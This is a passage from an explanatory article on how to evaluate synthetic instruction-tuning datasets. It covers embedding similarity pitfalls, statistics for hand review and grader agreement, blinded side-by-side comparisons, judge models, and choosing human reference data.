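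This is a demanding test, because the encoder has to place "over 15%" closer to 20% than to 5%. It could fail even if the embedding contained the number. Deng and colleagues therefore also trained a linear regression to predict the number from an answer's embedding. They measured its success with adjusted $R^2$, which corrects the share of variation explained, $R^2$, for the number of test examples $n$ and embedding dimensions $p$:

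$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}.$$

They report values from 1.01 to 4.98 and treat higher ones as better, but here higher values mean worse predictions. The values exceed 1 only because there were more dimensions than test examples, which makes the adjustment's denominator negative. If $n$ was 300, as their description implies, reversing the adjustment gives an $R^2$ of about 0.76 for the MPNet encoder and 0.81 to 0.94 for most of the larger ones. The embedding contained much of the information about the number, but cosine similarity hardly reflected it.

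Cao similarly improved negation detection without retraining the encoder, by giving more weight to the dimensions that best distinguished negations from paraphrases. *Focus On Facts* (2026) instead changes the training. For each of 83,689 passages, a language model wrote a longer version with the same facts and a near-copy with one fact or logical relation altered. The encoder then learns to place the original closer to the longer version than to the altered copy.

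### Mistakes that models actually make

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested whether similarity to a source document could reveal answers that the document didn't support. When the wrong answers came from other questions on the same broad subject, a score combining embeddings with two other measures caught 96% of them and flagged no correct answers. When ChatGPT had written the wrong answers, an embedding cutoff that caught about 95% of them also flagged every correct answer, even with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

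GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge model, flagged only 7% of the correct answers. It also caught only 67% of the wrong ones, so the comparison with embeddings isn't quite fair. But Sinha estimates that embeddings set to catch 67% of the wrong answers would still flag about 78% of the correct ones.

Planted faults can be a misleading test. Shuffling responses between instructions, for example, creates errors that are much easier to detect than the ones models usually make. A check that detects shuffled responses may still miss a wrong date in a plausible answer.

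*A novel hallucination classification framework* (2025) reports a more favourable result. In a sample of 100, incorrect answers formed a separate cluster, and their average embedding was farther from the reference answers than that of correct answers. But averages can differ even when many individual answers overlap. The kind of error also matters. Sinha found that GPT-3's biographies, which often contained invented facts, were easier to flag than ChatGPT's subtler mistakes.

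### Length

Some encoders make long texts look more alike than short ones. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With the BGE encoder, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150. The diversity score from the previous section would therefore fall from 0.55 to 0.39, even though the same people had written about the same things. With another encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, the average similarity stayed between 0.13 and 0.15.

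The effect of length was large enough to produce a false finding. An earlier study by Liu used DeBERTa, a model not trained to compare sentences, and reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022 relative to their earlier trend. Those comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped getting shorter. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed information about politics and date, and the difference between conservatives and liberals was still 81% as large. When they compared comments only within length bands, they found no significant difference with any of three encoders.

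Synthetic responses that are longer than human ones could look repetitive for the same reason. Matching response lengths in the two samples before comparing them is an easy precaution.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that the problem may come from averaging over changes of subject within a text, which are more common in longer texts. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) compared 4,410 paragraphs with paraphrases of different lengths and found no strong correlation between relative length and any one dimension of the embedding. It concludes that length alone is unlikely to change cosine similarity much, although many weak correlations could add up.

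### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Cosine similarity can also depend on arbitrary details of training. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proved this for simple models of the kind used to recommend films.

Suppose such a model represents a viewer as $(3, 1)$ and two films as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. It predicts the viewer's interest by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives 4 for the first film and 2 for the second. The cosine similarity between the films is 0. If we multiply each film's first entry by 10 and divide the viewer's first entry by 10, the predictions are still 4 and 2, but the films' similarity becomes $(100 - 1)/101 \approx 0.98$. If the training loss depends only on the predictions, it is the same for both versions.

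Steck and colleagues showed that one common training objective allows this rescaling and another doesn't. They expected similar problems in deep networks but didn't test any. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) responds that the ambiguity disappears when training uses cosine similarity itself, because rescaling would then change the training score. Sentence encoders such as all-mpnet-base-v2 are trained this way, so the 2024 proof by Steck and colleagues doesn't apply to them.

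The scale of the scores still depends on training. Training for the E5 encoders divided similarities by a "temperature" of 0.01 before comparing candidate partners. A candidate with a similarity only 0.05 higher than another's then counted as $e^{0.05/0.01} \approx 148$ times as likely to be the true partner. At a temperature of 0.05, the factor would be only 2.7. Training at a low temperature can therefore succeed even when all the similarities are close together. According to the model card for *multilingual e5 base*, its similarities usually fall between 0.7 and 1, and their order matters more than their values.

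*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. The table shows four of the encoders.

| Encoder | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Average human rating of pairs with a cosine near 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 17.5% | 0.70 to 0.76 |
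| bge-base | 41.8% | 0.63 |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 0.19 to 0.21 |

A cutoff that removes duplicates with one encoder could therefore remove barely related requests with another. Tacheny largely fixed this by using human ratings to convert each encoder's scores to a common scale. Coverage doesn't need this conversion because it depends only on which texts are closer to a given human text. But that order also varies between encoders. When Tacheny used two encoders to rank two sentence pairs by similarity, the rankings were opposite 8% to 15% of the time, depending on the encoders.

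### Difficulty and sentence patterns

Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*, mapped MediFlow, a dataset of medical tasks that GPT-4o wrote. It has nearly 700,000 instructions, most with several example inputs and outputs, and 2.5 million examples in total. To make the maps, they embedded the instructions with text-embedding-3-large, kept 256 dimensions, reduced these to 50 with PCA, and then applied t-SNE.

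Colouring the dots by task, such as summarisation or diagnosis, or by type of medical document revealed large-scale structure. Colouring them by output format, either plain text or structured JSON, revealed smaller-scale structure, often pairs of neighbouring blobs. Colouring them by difficulty revealed no clear pattern.

The apparent absence of difficulty from the embeddings may be partly due to the labels, which record the difficulty that the researchers requested. GPT-4o may not have delivered it. The prompt also told GPT-4o to describe the task and output format in detail but never to mention the difficulty level, so difficulty was the only one of the three without explicit wording in the instructions. Reducing the embeddings to two dimensions could also have lost some information. A better test would be to have clinicians rate a sample for difficulty and then try to predict their ratings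 from the full embeddings.

Embeddings can also hide repeated sentence patterns. In *Visualizing Linguistic Diversity of Text Datasets Synthesized by Large Language Models*, Reif, Kahng and Petridis (2023) used a model to expand 5 to 10 handwritten examples into 500, once for dialogue and once for music requests. They built a tool that can group texts by embedding, shared words, or syntax (the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech).

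"Music that sounds like nature" and "songs that sound like summer" have the same syntax but different subjects. Their ROUGE-L score is 0.4, so both would also pass the 0.7 filter in *Self-Instruct*. Grouping texts by syntax helped the researchers quickly find many music requests with this pattern, and they worried that a model trained on them would overuse it. They considered embeddings less effective for this because embeddings mix syntax with meaning. They based this judgement on using their grouping tool and did not measure the difference. The tool works best on texts of fewer than ten tokens.

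### Which encoder, and which half of the pair?

The choice of encoder can change the conclusion. Before any correction for length, the difference between conservatives and liberals in Liu and Shu's data was about six times as large with DeBERTa as with all-mpnet-base-v2, measured against each series' normal monthly variation. Trying a second encoder would have raised doubts about the original finding.

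If several encoders agree that human and synthetic requests differ, the difference is less likely to be an artifact of one encoder. Agreement is more convincing when the encoders were trained differently, because similar encoders tend to leave out the same information. In the polar bear example, eight of nine encoders agreed on the wrong answer. A measure based on words or syntax is a more independent check.

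It matters just as much whether the instruction or the output is embedded. Corbeil and colleagues also had GPT-4o write subtly wrong outputs for some MediFlow instructions, so that a model could learn to prefer the right ones. Embedding only the instructions would miss these errors, while embedding the outputs could reveal some of them, but probably not a changed dose. Embedding both together wouldn't help much either, because the instructions average 301 tokens and the outputs only 79, so the instruction would mostly determine the embedding.

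### Why topic may be enough

The main defence of embeddings is that a coverage check mostly needs to compare topics. A check for subjects that people ask about but the synthetic data misses should treat "What is 15% of 80?" and "What is 20% of 60?" as neighbours. With an encoder that was highly sensitive to numbers, it could report a gap wherever the synthetic data used different figures. The correctness of the answers needs a separate quality check anyway.

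There is good evidence that the best encoders group texts by topic well. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and 13 encoders could sort the same texts into groups that matched the official categories. On four English datasets, the best encoder scored 85.1 and people scored 67.4. This may understate people's ability, because each task had only 30 texts and the official categories were sometimes debatable. Two annotators who sorted scientific papers agreed no more than expected by chance.

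The popular encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 59.7 on the English datasets, below the human average. On an Arabic dataset it scored 21.4, compared with 76.0 for a person and 78.8 for the best encoder. A coverage check on Arabic requests would need a different encoder.

Coverage can also include properties other than topic, such as difficulty. If people ask both easy and hard questions about probability and the synthetic data contains only easy ones, the hard questions may still have synthetic neighbours in the embedding space. Finding that gap requires difficulty labels for both datasets.

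## What do side-by-side comparisons and hand review of examples show?

A person reading an instruction-response pair can notice faults that mostly don't show up in an embedding, such as a wrong dose or an answer to a different question. How much such a review reveals about the whole dataset depends on how the researchers chose the examples and who judged them.

Three ways of reviewing examples are easy to confuse. Many papers print a few examples picked by their authors, which show what kinds of text the dataset contains. In some, people also grade a random sample, which gives an estimate of how common faults are. In a blinded paired comparison, people see a human and a synthetic text for the same task side by side, without knowing which is which. This can show whether they prefer one source to the other.

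### Examples that authors choose

*Self-Instruct* lists good and bad examples from its dataset. In one good example, GPT-3 described the video game *The Legend of Zelda* using only verbs: "Explore, fight, solve, upgrade, repeat". In one bad example, it answered "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python code. The lists prove that the dataset contains both kinds, but they don't show how common either is.

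Chosen examples can also show how strict the reviewer was. One entry on the good list explains how to tie shoelaces to someone who has never done it. GPT-3's instructions are to make a loop, pull the other end through it, wrap the lace around the shoe several times and tuck in the end. The reviewer marked this response as correct and acceptable, but a stricter reviewer might well have rejected it.

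Before-and-after examples have the same limitation. In *Ensemble-Instruct*, Lee, Sultan and colleagues (2023) had several small models answer each synthetic instruction and kept an answer only if the models' answers overlapped enough. In one example, the task was to find the largest number in a list. The original answer was another list of numbers, and the new one was 50, which was correct. This shows how the method can help, but not how often it does, or how often it replaces a good answer with a worse one.

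### Grading a random sample

The *Self-Instruct* researchers also drew 200 instructions at random, with one worked example for each, and one of them graded the results.

| What the grader checked | Share that passed |
| --- | --- |
| The instruction sets a task that makes sense | 92% |
| The input suits the instruction | 79% |
| The output is an acceptable answer | 58% |
| Instruction, input and output all pass | 54% |

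Separate questions are more useful than a single grade because they show where the problem is. Here, the outputs were the weakest part. When the researchers had a better model rewrite all the outputs and trained GPT-3 on the new data, it did 10% better in a human evaluation than when trained on the original data.

But even the original data was very useful. Training on it raised GPT-3's average ROUGE-L score against the reference answers on 119 language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT-001, which OpenAI had trained on private user data and human-written labels, scored 40.8. *Self-Instruct* suggests that the faulty examples still helped because most were in the correct format or partly right. This is plausible, since GPT-3 barely responded to instructions before this training, and a wrong answer in the right format could still teach it to give a short, relevant reply and stop. A model that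 already follows instructions would have less to gain from such examples.

Lee and colleagues did a similar review, in which one author graded 140 examples and rated 70.7% as good, 20.7% as bad and 8.6% as doubtful. The share of good examples is probably a little lower in the full dataset. Of the 100 graded examples without a separate input, 77% were good, compared with 55% of the 40 that had one. The full dataset is split almost evenly between the two types, so its share of good examples is closer to 66%, the average of the two rates.

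*DoG-Instruct* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) required more checking from graders, who had to use a search engine to look up evidence for the claims in 50 examples from each of six datasets. The table shows five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the responses | Response follows the instruction | Response contains factual errors | Text is fluent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 94% | 22% | 92% |
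| Evol-Instruct | GPT-3.5 | 94% | 18% | 94% |
| LongForm | Mostly human-written documents | 76% | 14% | 84% |
| Humpback, unofficial version | Human-written web pages | 48% | 12% | 62% |
| DoG-Instruct | Human-written documents, edited by a model | 96% | 12% | 96% |

Humpback uses the backtranslation method described earlier, in which a model writes a request to fit a web page. Its responses had few factual errors but often didn't do what the request asked. Alpaca-GPT-4 followed instructions far better but made more factual errors, so a reviewer who checked only one of these qualities would have ranked the two datasets differently depending on which one they checked.

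The fact-checking may not have been very thorough. The whole review took about eight person-hours, or at most 1.6 minutes for each of the 300 examples. That is enough to look up one date, but not to check every claim in a response of several hundred words.

More recent reviews often use several graders, some from outside the research team. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for teaching models to find buttons, menus and other elements on a computer screen. Three outside annotators checked 100 random instructions, most likely a mixture of model-written ones and filled-in templates. By majority vote, they found errors in 4%.

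Error rates from different reviews are comparable only if the graders applied similar standards to similar tasks. The drop from 46% faulty in 2023 to 4% in 2025 therefore doesn't mean that synthetic data improved by that much. Feizi and colleagues' annotators only judged whether the instruction accurately described the screen element. The model that wrote the descriptions also had an easier task than GPT-3, because it received a screenshot and the element's name and position.

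*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined a judge model with human review. The dataset contains situations in which a user asks for the wrong thing, such as reinstalling a software package that is already installed, because they misunderstand the problem. Language models wrote the situations and the conversations around them, and GPT-5.2 scored them from 0 to 5. The researchers sent anything below 4 back for revision and discarded it if it still failed after five rounds. Outside experts then gave the 390 test cases an average score of 4.34, slightly below the judge's 4.41, with the lowest marks for the realism of the conversations.

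The experts' scores are better evidence than GPT-5.2's, because the data included only examples that GPT-5.2 had scored highly, which guaranteed a high average. But the experts' average could also be high even if some cases had serious faults. If 20 of the 390 cases had scored 0 and the rest had averaged 4.57, the overall average would still have been 4.34.

Reviewers also find faults in human data. When Liang and colleagues checked 100 examples from their mostly human-sourced Chinese dataset, acceptance rates on each of four criteria were above 95% but not 100%.

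### What a sample of 100 can miss

If a random sample of $n$ examples contains a share $\hat{p}$ of faulty ones, a standard 95% interval for the share in the whole dataset, called the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For four errors in 100, the interval is 1.6% to 9.8%. Feizi and colleagues trained their models on 700,000 instructions, so between 11,000 and 69,000 of them could plausibly be faulty.

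| Review | Faulty examples in the sample | 95% interval for the whole dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Self-Instruct*, any fault | 92 of 200 | 39% to 53% |
| Feizi and colleagues, inaccurate instruction | 4 of 100 | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, factual errors in DoG-Instruct | 6 of 50 | 6% to 24% |
| Chen and colleagues, factual errors in Alpaca-GPT-4 | 11 of 50 | 13% to 35% |

The last two intervals overlap a lot. If the two datasets had equal error rates, a difference at least as large as 6 against 11 would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Chen and colleagues' sample is therefore too small to show that DoG-Instruct has fewer factual errors than Alpaca-GPT-4. It is large enough to show that DoG-Instruct's responses follow their instructions more often than Humpback's (96% against 48%).

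If a hand review finds no errors in a random sample of 100 examples, about 3% of the dataset could still be faulty. When a share $p$ of the dataset is faulty, the chance that the sample contains no faulty examples is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 3%.

A review of 100 random examples will usually miss rare faults. If a fault affects one example in a thousand, the chance that none of the 100 has it is $0.999^{100} \approx 90\%$, yet a dataset of 700,000 would contain 700 such examples. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, graders would have to read about 3,000 random examples, which would take 80 hours at 1.6 minutes each.

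Reviewers can find rare faults faster by reading the examples that a map or a classifier picks out as unusual. But they still need a random sample to estimate the share of faults in the whole dataset, because the share among the unusual examples can differ.

These calculations assume that graders notice every fault. A researcher can test this by adding examples with known faults to the review sample without telling the graders. If they catch 15 of 20, they miss about a quarter of faults of that kind, so finding four faults in 100 examples would suggest there were really five or six. The planted faults need to be about as hard to spot as the real ones.

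### When graders disagree

With only one grader, we can't tell whether another person would have agreed. For *LuxIT*, Valline, Lothritz and colleagues (2025) had the DeepSeek-R1 model write instruction-response pairs in Luxembourgish from news and Wikipedia articles. Three native speakers then graded 100 random pairs from 1 to 3 on language, factual accuracy, following the instruction, and helpfulness. A pair failed if the majority gave it the lowest grade on any criterion, and only 69 of the 100 passed.

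The graders agreed poorly. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement, $p_o$, with the rate expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Valline and colleagues measured agreement among three graders with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.243 for language and −0.019 for factual accuracy.

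Kappa can be negative even when graders give the same verdict most of the time. Suppose two graders each approve 95 of 100 examples and reject five, with no example rejected by both. They agree on 90 examples. By chance they would agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$, so kappa is $(0.90 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905) \approx -0.05$. Something similar probably happened with factual accuracy in LuxIT, since most of the grades were 3.

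Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, avoided kappa for this reason. Their collection contains 502,818 instruction-response pairs in five European languages, some translated and some newly generated. Two graders with university-level expertise in the language independently checked 50 or 60 examples from most of the datasets in each language. They rated between 72% and 100% positively. Italian instructions with explicit constraints scored lowest, because some responses broke the constraints and some instructions lacked necessary context.

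Baiamonte and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently, and it was never below 0.87. AC2 is 0.89 for the two graders in the example above, although they didn't agree on any faulty example. A high AC2 can therefore support the claim that most of the data is good without showing that the graders agree on which examples are bad, which matters if the next step is to remove them. Papers could also report how many of the examples rejected by one grader the other rejected too.

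Agreement between reviewers depends heavily on what they are judging. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), one author marked models' answers as correct or incorrect using a list of reference answers, and a second author repeated part of the work. Kappa was 0.88 for trivia questions and 0.75 for deliberately ambiguous ones. In *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026), two annotators assigned 60 synthetic questions to fine-grained categories and agreed only 28.6% of the time, even counting partial matches. Their agreement on whether answers were correct was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47, although 98.2% of the answers were acceptable.

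Graders also need a way to check the facts. Valline and colleagues told theirs to use only the instruction and response, without the original article. A native speaker can judge the grammar of a sentence about a local election this way, but may not know whether the vote count is right. High marks for accuracy under these conditions mean only that graders noticed few errors, and some claims may still be false.

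### Comparing human and model answers side by side

Grading synthetic examples alone doesn't show whether people would have done better. While developing Llama 2, a family of open models, Meta's researchers trained a model on requests and answers they had paid people to write. They then compared the model's answers with human-written ones on 180 examples. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the model's answers were surprisingly "often competitive" with the human ones. The team concluded that it could shift effort from having people write answers to having them choose between models' answers.

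The finding may have been good enough for that decision, but it is hard to use as evidence about synthetic data in general. The paper describes the comparison in two sentences, without reporting scores, who judged the answers, or whether the judges knew which ones the model had written. "Often competitive" could mean that the model's answer was better 30% of the time or 60% of the time. Even an exact 50-50 split among 180 pairs would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

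### Designing a fair comparison

A more informative comparison could use Ma and colleagues' dataset, in which Llama 3.1 answered messages that people had sent to chatbots. A researcher could draw 200 of the messages at random, pay capable people to answer them, and show graders the human and model answers to each message. If the humans and the model answered different messages, graders might prefer one set of answers only because its messages were easier.

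Matching is harder when a model wrote the instructions as well as the responses. To compare the responses, researchers can have people answer the synthetic instructions. To compare the instructions, they could pair each synthetic instruction with a human one on the same topic, but they should report how many had no good match, because dropping those would hide the instructions that are least like human ones.

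Chen and colleagues used another form of matching to compare ways of generating data. They ran their own method on the same 100 documents used for earlier datasets, then had people compare the resulting pairs with the earlier ones. Differences between the documents therefore couldn't explain the result.

Graders shouldn't know which answer came from a person, so the researcher has to remove labels, put the two answers in random order, and delete giveaways such as "As an AI language model". *Self-Instruct* used part of this procedure to compare trained models, but not to review its data. Two of the researchers agreed on a standard, then rated anonymous answers in random order. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.58 on a four-level scale and 0.75 on whether an answer was acceptable.

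Length and format can also reveal the source or influence the grader directly. Chen and colleagues trained the same base model on eight different datasets and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The model with the shortest answers, averaging 142 tokens, won 2.9% of the time, while the one with the longest, averaging 1,149, won 53.1%. Among the other six, models with longer answers mostly won more often too. Longer answers may have been more helpful, but the comparison can't separate that from a preference for length.

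Researchers can control for length and formatting by asking both the human writers and the model for answers of about 150 words in plain paragraphs. For existing data, they can compare only pairs of similar length and remove differences in formatting. But if the synthetic responses are long-winded, matching for length hides a real fault, so it makes sense to report the result both with and without matching.

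Side-by-side judgements are often difficult, so they need several graders. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three people each chose the better of two options for 150 pairs, and they were unanimous on only 51%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On average, any two of them agreed on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, which gives a kappa-like score of $(0.68 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) \approx 0.35$. *Llama 2* similarly reports that people agreed more when one answer was clearly better and less when the two were similar. Forcing graders to pick a winner can turn near-ties into noise, so they should be able to record a tie or a slight preference.

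The number of pairs also matters. If there is no real preference, 100 pairs will often split 55 to 45 by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation only once the split reaches about 61 to 39.

Finally, the researcher has to decide what to ask the graders. They can be asked which answer a person wrote, which tests fidelity, or which answer is better, which tests relative quality. A grader might identify every synthetic answer by its cheerful opening sentence and still prefer most of them. Since both answers to a question can be wrong, graders should also check each one separately. Because the comparison uses matched tasks, it can't show whether the synthetic data covers everything that people ask about.

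### Judge models as reviewers

Human grading is too slow for hundreds of thousands of examples, so researchers often use judge models. How closely these models' grades match human grades varies widely.

Model judges do best when they have something definite to check against. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), GPT-4o mini marked answers to mathematics problems as right or wrong. On three sets of problems, its verdicts matched those of science and engineering students, who had reference answers, 91% to 95% of the time. Ruan and colleagues gave their judge a checklist for each case, and its verdicts on 300 model answers matched those of human experts 83% to 87% of the time. Neither result shows how well a judge would do on a new instruction-response pair with no reference answer.

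*SynAE* (2026) tested Mistral-7B as a judge of synthetic data. The model judged whether each of 100 model-written examples used software tools correctly, and its kappa with human labels was 0.61, which is fairly good for a small, old model.

The results for LuxIT were much worse. GPT-5-mini graded the same pairs that the native speakers graded, using the same four criteria. Like them, it did not have the source article.

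| Criterion | Agreement among people (kappa) | Agreement of judge with people (kappa) | Average grade from people | Average grade from judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 0.243 | 0.121 | 2.24 | 2.19 |
| Factual accuracy | −0.019 | −0.058 | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Following the instruction | 0.102 | 0.224 | 2.93 | 2.80 |
| Helpfulness | 0.090 | 0.076 | 2.29 | 2.74 |

The judge can't be the only reason for the low agreement, because the people barely agreed with each other. But the judge and the people also differed consistently in what they marked down. The average and standard deviation of the people's helpfulness grades imply that about 28 of the 100 pairs got the lowest grade. Across the full dataset, GPT-5-mini gave that grade to only one pair in a thousand. It rejected pairs mostly for factual errors, which the people graded more leniently.

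GPT-5-mini accepted 92.6% of the full dataset, while human reviewers accepted 69% of a 100-example sample. The 95% interval for the human figure is 59% to 77%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Valline and colleagues call this a leniency bias in the judge. More specifically, its ratings were lenient on helpfulness and strict on facts. A developer who relied on them would have kept many requests that native speakers considered pointless or badly answered.

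A judge can also share the teacher model's mistakes. If both models learned the same wrong date, the judge will mark it correct on every run. Using a judge from a different developer reduces this risk, but models trained on similar web text may still have learned some of the same errors.

The great advantage of judge models is that they can check every example. Suppose 700 of 700,000 examples have a particular fault, and a judge flags all of them along with 1% of the good examples. People reviewing the roughly 7,700 flagged examples would find the fault in about one of every eleven, compared with one in a thousand in a random sample. This works only if the judge can detect the fault, which the researcher can test by planting faulty examples in the data.

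People still need to check both what the judge accepts and what it rejects. Suppose a judge accepts 9,000 of 10,000 pairs. People read 100 random accepted pairs and 100 random rejected ones, and find 10 faulty pairs in the first sample and 60 in the second. The best estimate is that the original dataset had $900 + 600 = 1{,}500$ faulty pairs, and that the judge removed 600 of them, left 900 in, and discarded 400 good pairs.

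## Which human data is the right standard of comparison?

"Human data" can mean tasks that researchers or paid workers wrote for a dataset, messages that people typed because they wanted something, or answers from experts. A synthetic dataset can match one of these and differ greatly from another, so a claim that it resembles human data means little unless the researcher names the reference set.

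### Three kinds of human reference

In a survey at Warsaw University of Technology, described below, students asked questions like "Session end date?" Someone commissioned to write the same question for a dataset would probably use a full sentence, with enough context for a stranger to answer it. A synthetic pair with a polished question and the right date would then match the commissioned question and an expert's answer, but not what the student typed.

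| Human reference | Example | What it is a good standard for | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks written to order | Dolly, or the 175 seeds of *Self-Instruct* | Whether requests are clear and complete | Writers pick from tasks that they were assigned or happened to think of |
| Messages typed by users | WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M | What people ask, how often, and in what words | One service's users, with many requests that nobody could answer as written |
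| Expert answers | Worked solutions to physics problems | Whether responses are correct | Expensive, scarce and sometimes wrong |

Published reference sets often mix commissioned tasks with messages people typed to chatbots. Zhu and colleagues built RealQuestions, a set of human instructions, from seven collections they describe as human-labelled. These include Dolly, which contains commissioned tasks, and ShareGPT and WildChat, which contain typed messages. RealQuestions also draws on UltraChat, which the same paper lists elsewhere as synthetic. Cleaning and removing duplicates reduced 1.92 million conversations to 690,000. Zhu and colleagues then used a Llama 3 model to score each instruction on seven criteria for a challenging prompt, and kept only the 29,000 with full marks.

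This selection suited the purpose of finding demanding examples to guide a generator. But a model chose the final set, which is about 4% of the cleaned messages, and "Session end date?" would almost certainly have been rejected. A researcher who measured coverage against RealQuestions would learn how well the synthetic data covers difficult requests, but very little about how well it covers ordinary ones.

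### How typed queries differ from generated ones

The clearest measurements of this gap come from search and from systems that answer questions using a set of documents, rather than from instruction tuning. People write differently in a search box than to a chatbot, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in instruction data, but the same kinds of gap are worth looking for there.

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compares 1,000 real queries from the logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia with three synthetic sets of the same size. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from the encyclopedia's articles. Its prompt included real queries as examples of style, but its queries averaged 21.5 words, compared with 7.0 for the real ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the other two sets by rewriting the GPT-5.2 queries, once as keyword phrases, which averaged 6.5 words, and once as conversational questions.

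| Length of query | Real | Synthetic keyword phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 word | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 2–3 words | 18.5% | 10.9% |
| 4–7 words | 42.2% | 57.9% |
| 8–15 words | 23.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 or more words | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The average lengths are almost the same, but the synthetic phrases cluster in the middle, partly because the prompt specified 5 to 10 words. The table shows that a dataset can match human data on average length and still lack the shortest and longest requests. Given the prompt, it doesn't show that models can't write one-word queries. Real users also mixed styles more than either synthetic set did. About 30% of the real queries contained a question mark, compared with 11% of the keyword phrases and 99% of the conversational questions.

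The paper's headline result is harder to accept because it appears to compare two different measures. The encyclopedia's system can search for a query directly or first have a model expand it, which is slower. Hussain and Nielbo report that the synthetic queries implied a need for expansion over 90% of the time, while only 27.8% of real queries needed it. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the best direct search found nothing. The 90% figure appears to count every query for which the slower method succeeded, including those that direct search could have handled. When the synthetic sets are measured the same way as the real queries, the paper's tables give between 21% and 38%, a range that includes the real queries' 27.8%.

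Another comparison found a larger difference, in what people ask about. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) were preparing a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw. They collected 322 questions that 89 students had recently needed answered, and had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 more from the faculty's web pages and documents. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones. The academic calendar accounted for another 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones. The generated questions over-represented internships by a factor of four.

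The students' questions were concentrated on so few pages that a system could do well without reading the questions. Of the 165 that a single page could answer, a quarter needed the same page. A system that always returned the five most requested pages would include the right one for 54.5% of these questions, compared with 23.3% of the generated ones. The best of the three search systems that Kucia and Gawlik tested also scored 54.5% on the students' questions. On the generated questions, all three scored between 82% and 90%.

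No single page answered the other 157 student questions, 49% of the total. Some depended on live information or the student's own circumstances, and others were too vague. Every generated question had a source page because the generator started from one. Instruction data built from documents will also lack questions that no single document answers, unless its designers add them, as SYNTH's builders did.

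Some of the Warsaw gap may come from the method. Students may write more tersely in a survey than they would to a chatbot, and the generator ran on its default settings, without being asked for short or repetitive questions. The unequal sample sizes don't explain the gap. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random sets of 165 generated questions, and one search system averaged 0.896 across them and never scored below 0.824, compared with 0.527 on the students' questions.

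Kucia and Gawlik also argue that synthetic questions can lead developers to choose the wrong system. The system that scored highest on generated questions came slightly behind on the students' questions, at 0.527 against 0.545. The gap was three questions out of 165, so it is safer to conclude only that the system's advantage disappeared. This fits with *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025), which compared 51 human search queries with 31 written by models. Search systems tended to score higher on the synthetic queries, but their ranking changed less than their scores did. The human queries were also shorter and used the word "what" about twice as often.

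### Replies as well as requests

People's replies can also differ from a model's. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, by Wu and Khatua, describes a Stanford project to train a model that responds to posts as real users would. One Reddit post asked whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives. A model gave a balanced answer when given a simple prompt. A more careful prompt got it to take a side, but for much the same reasons each time. The human replies varied much more in emotional tone. They included mockery of the poster, an analysis of why Reddit was becoming political, and an objection that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

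Wu and Khatua then measured how predictable the replies were to another model, Qwen3-8B. For a reply with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, they used the average log probability

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

GPT-4o-mini's replies were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own. Human replies were less predictable, and their scores were much more spread out.

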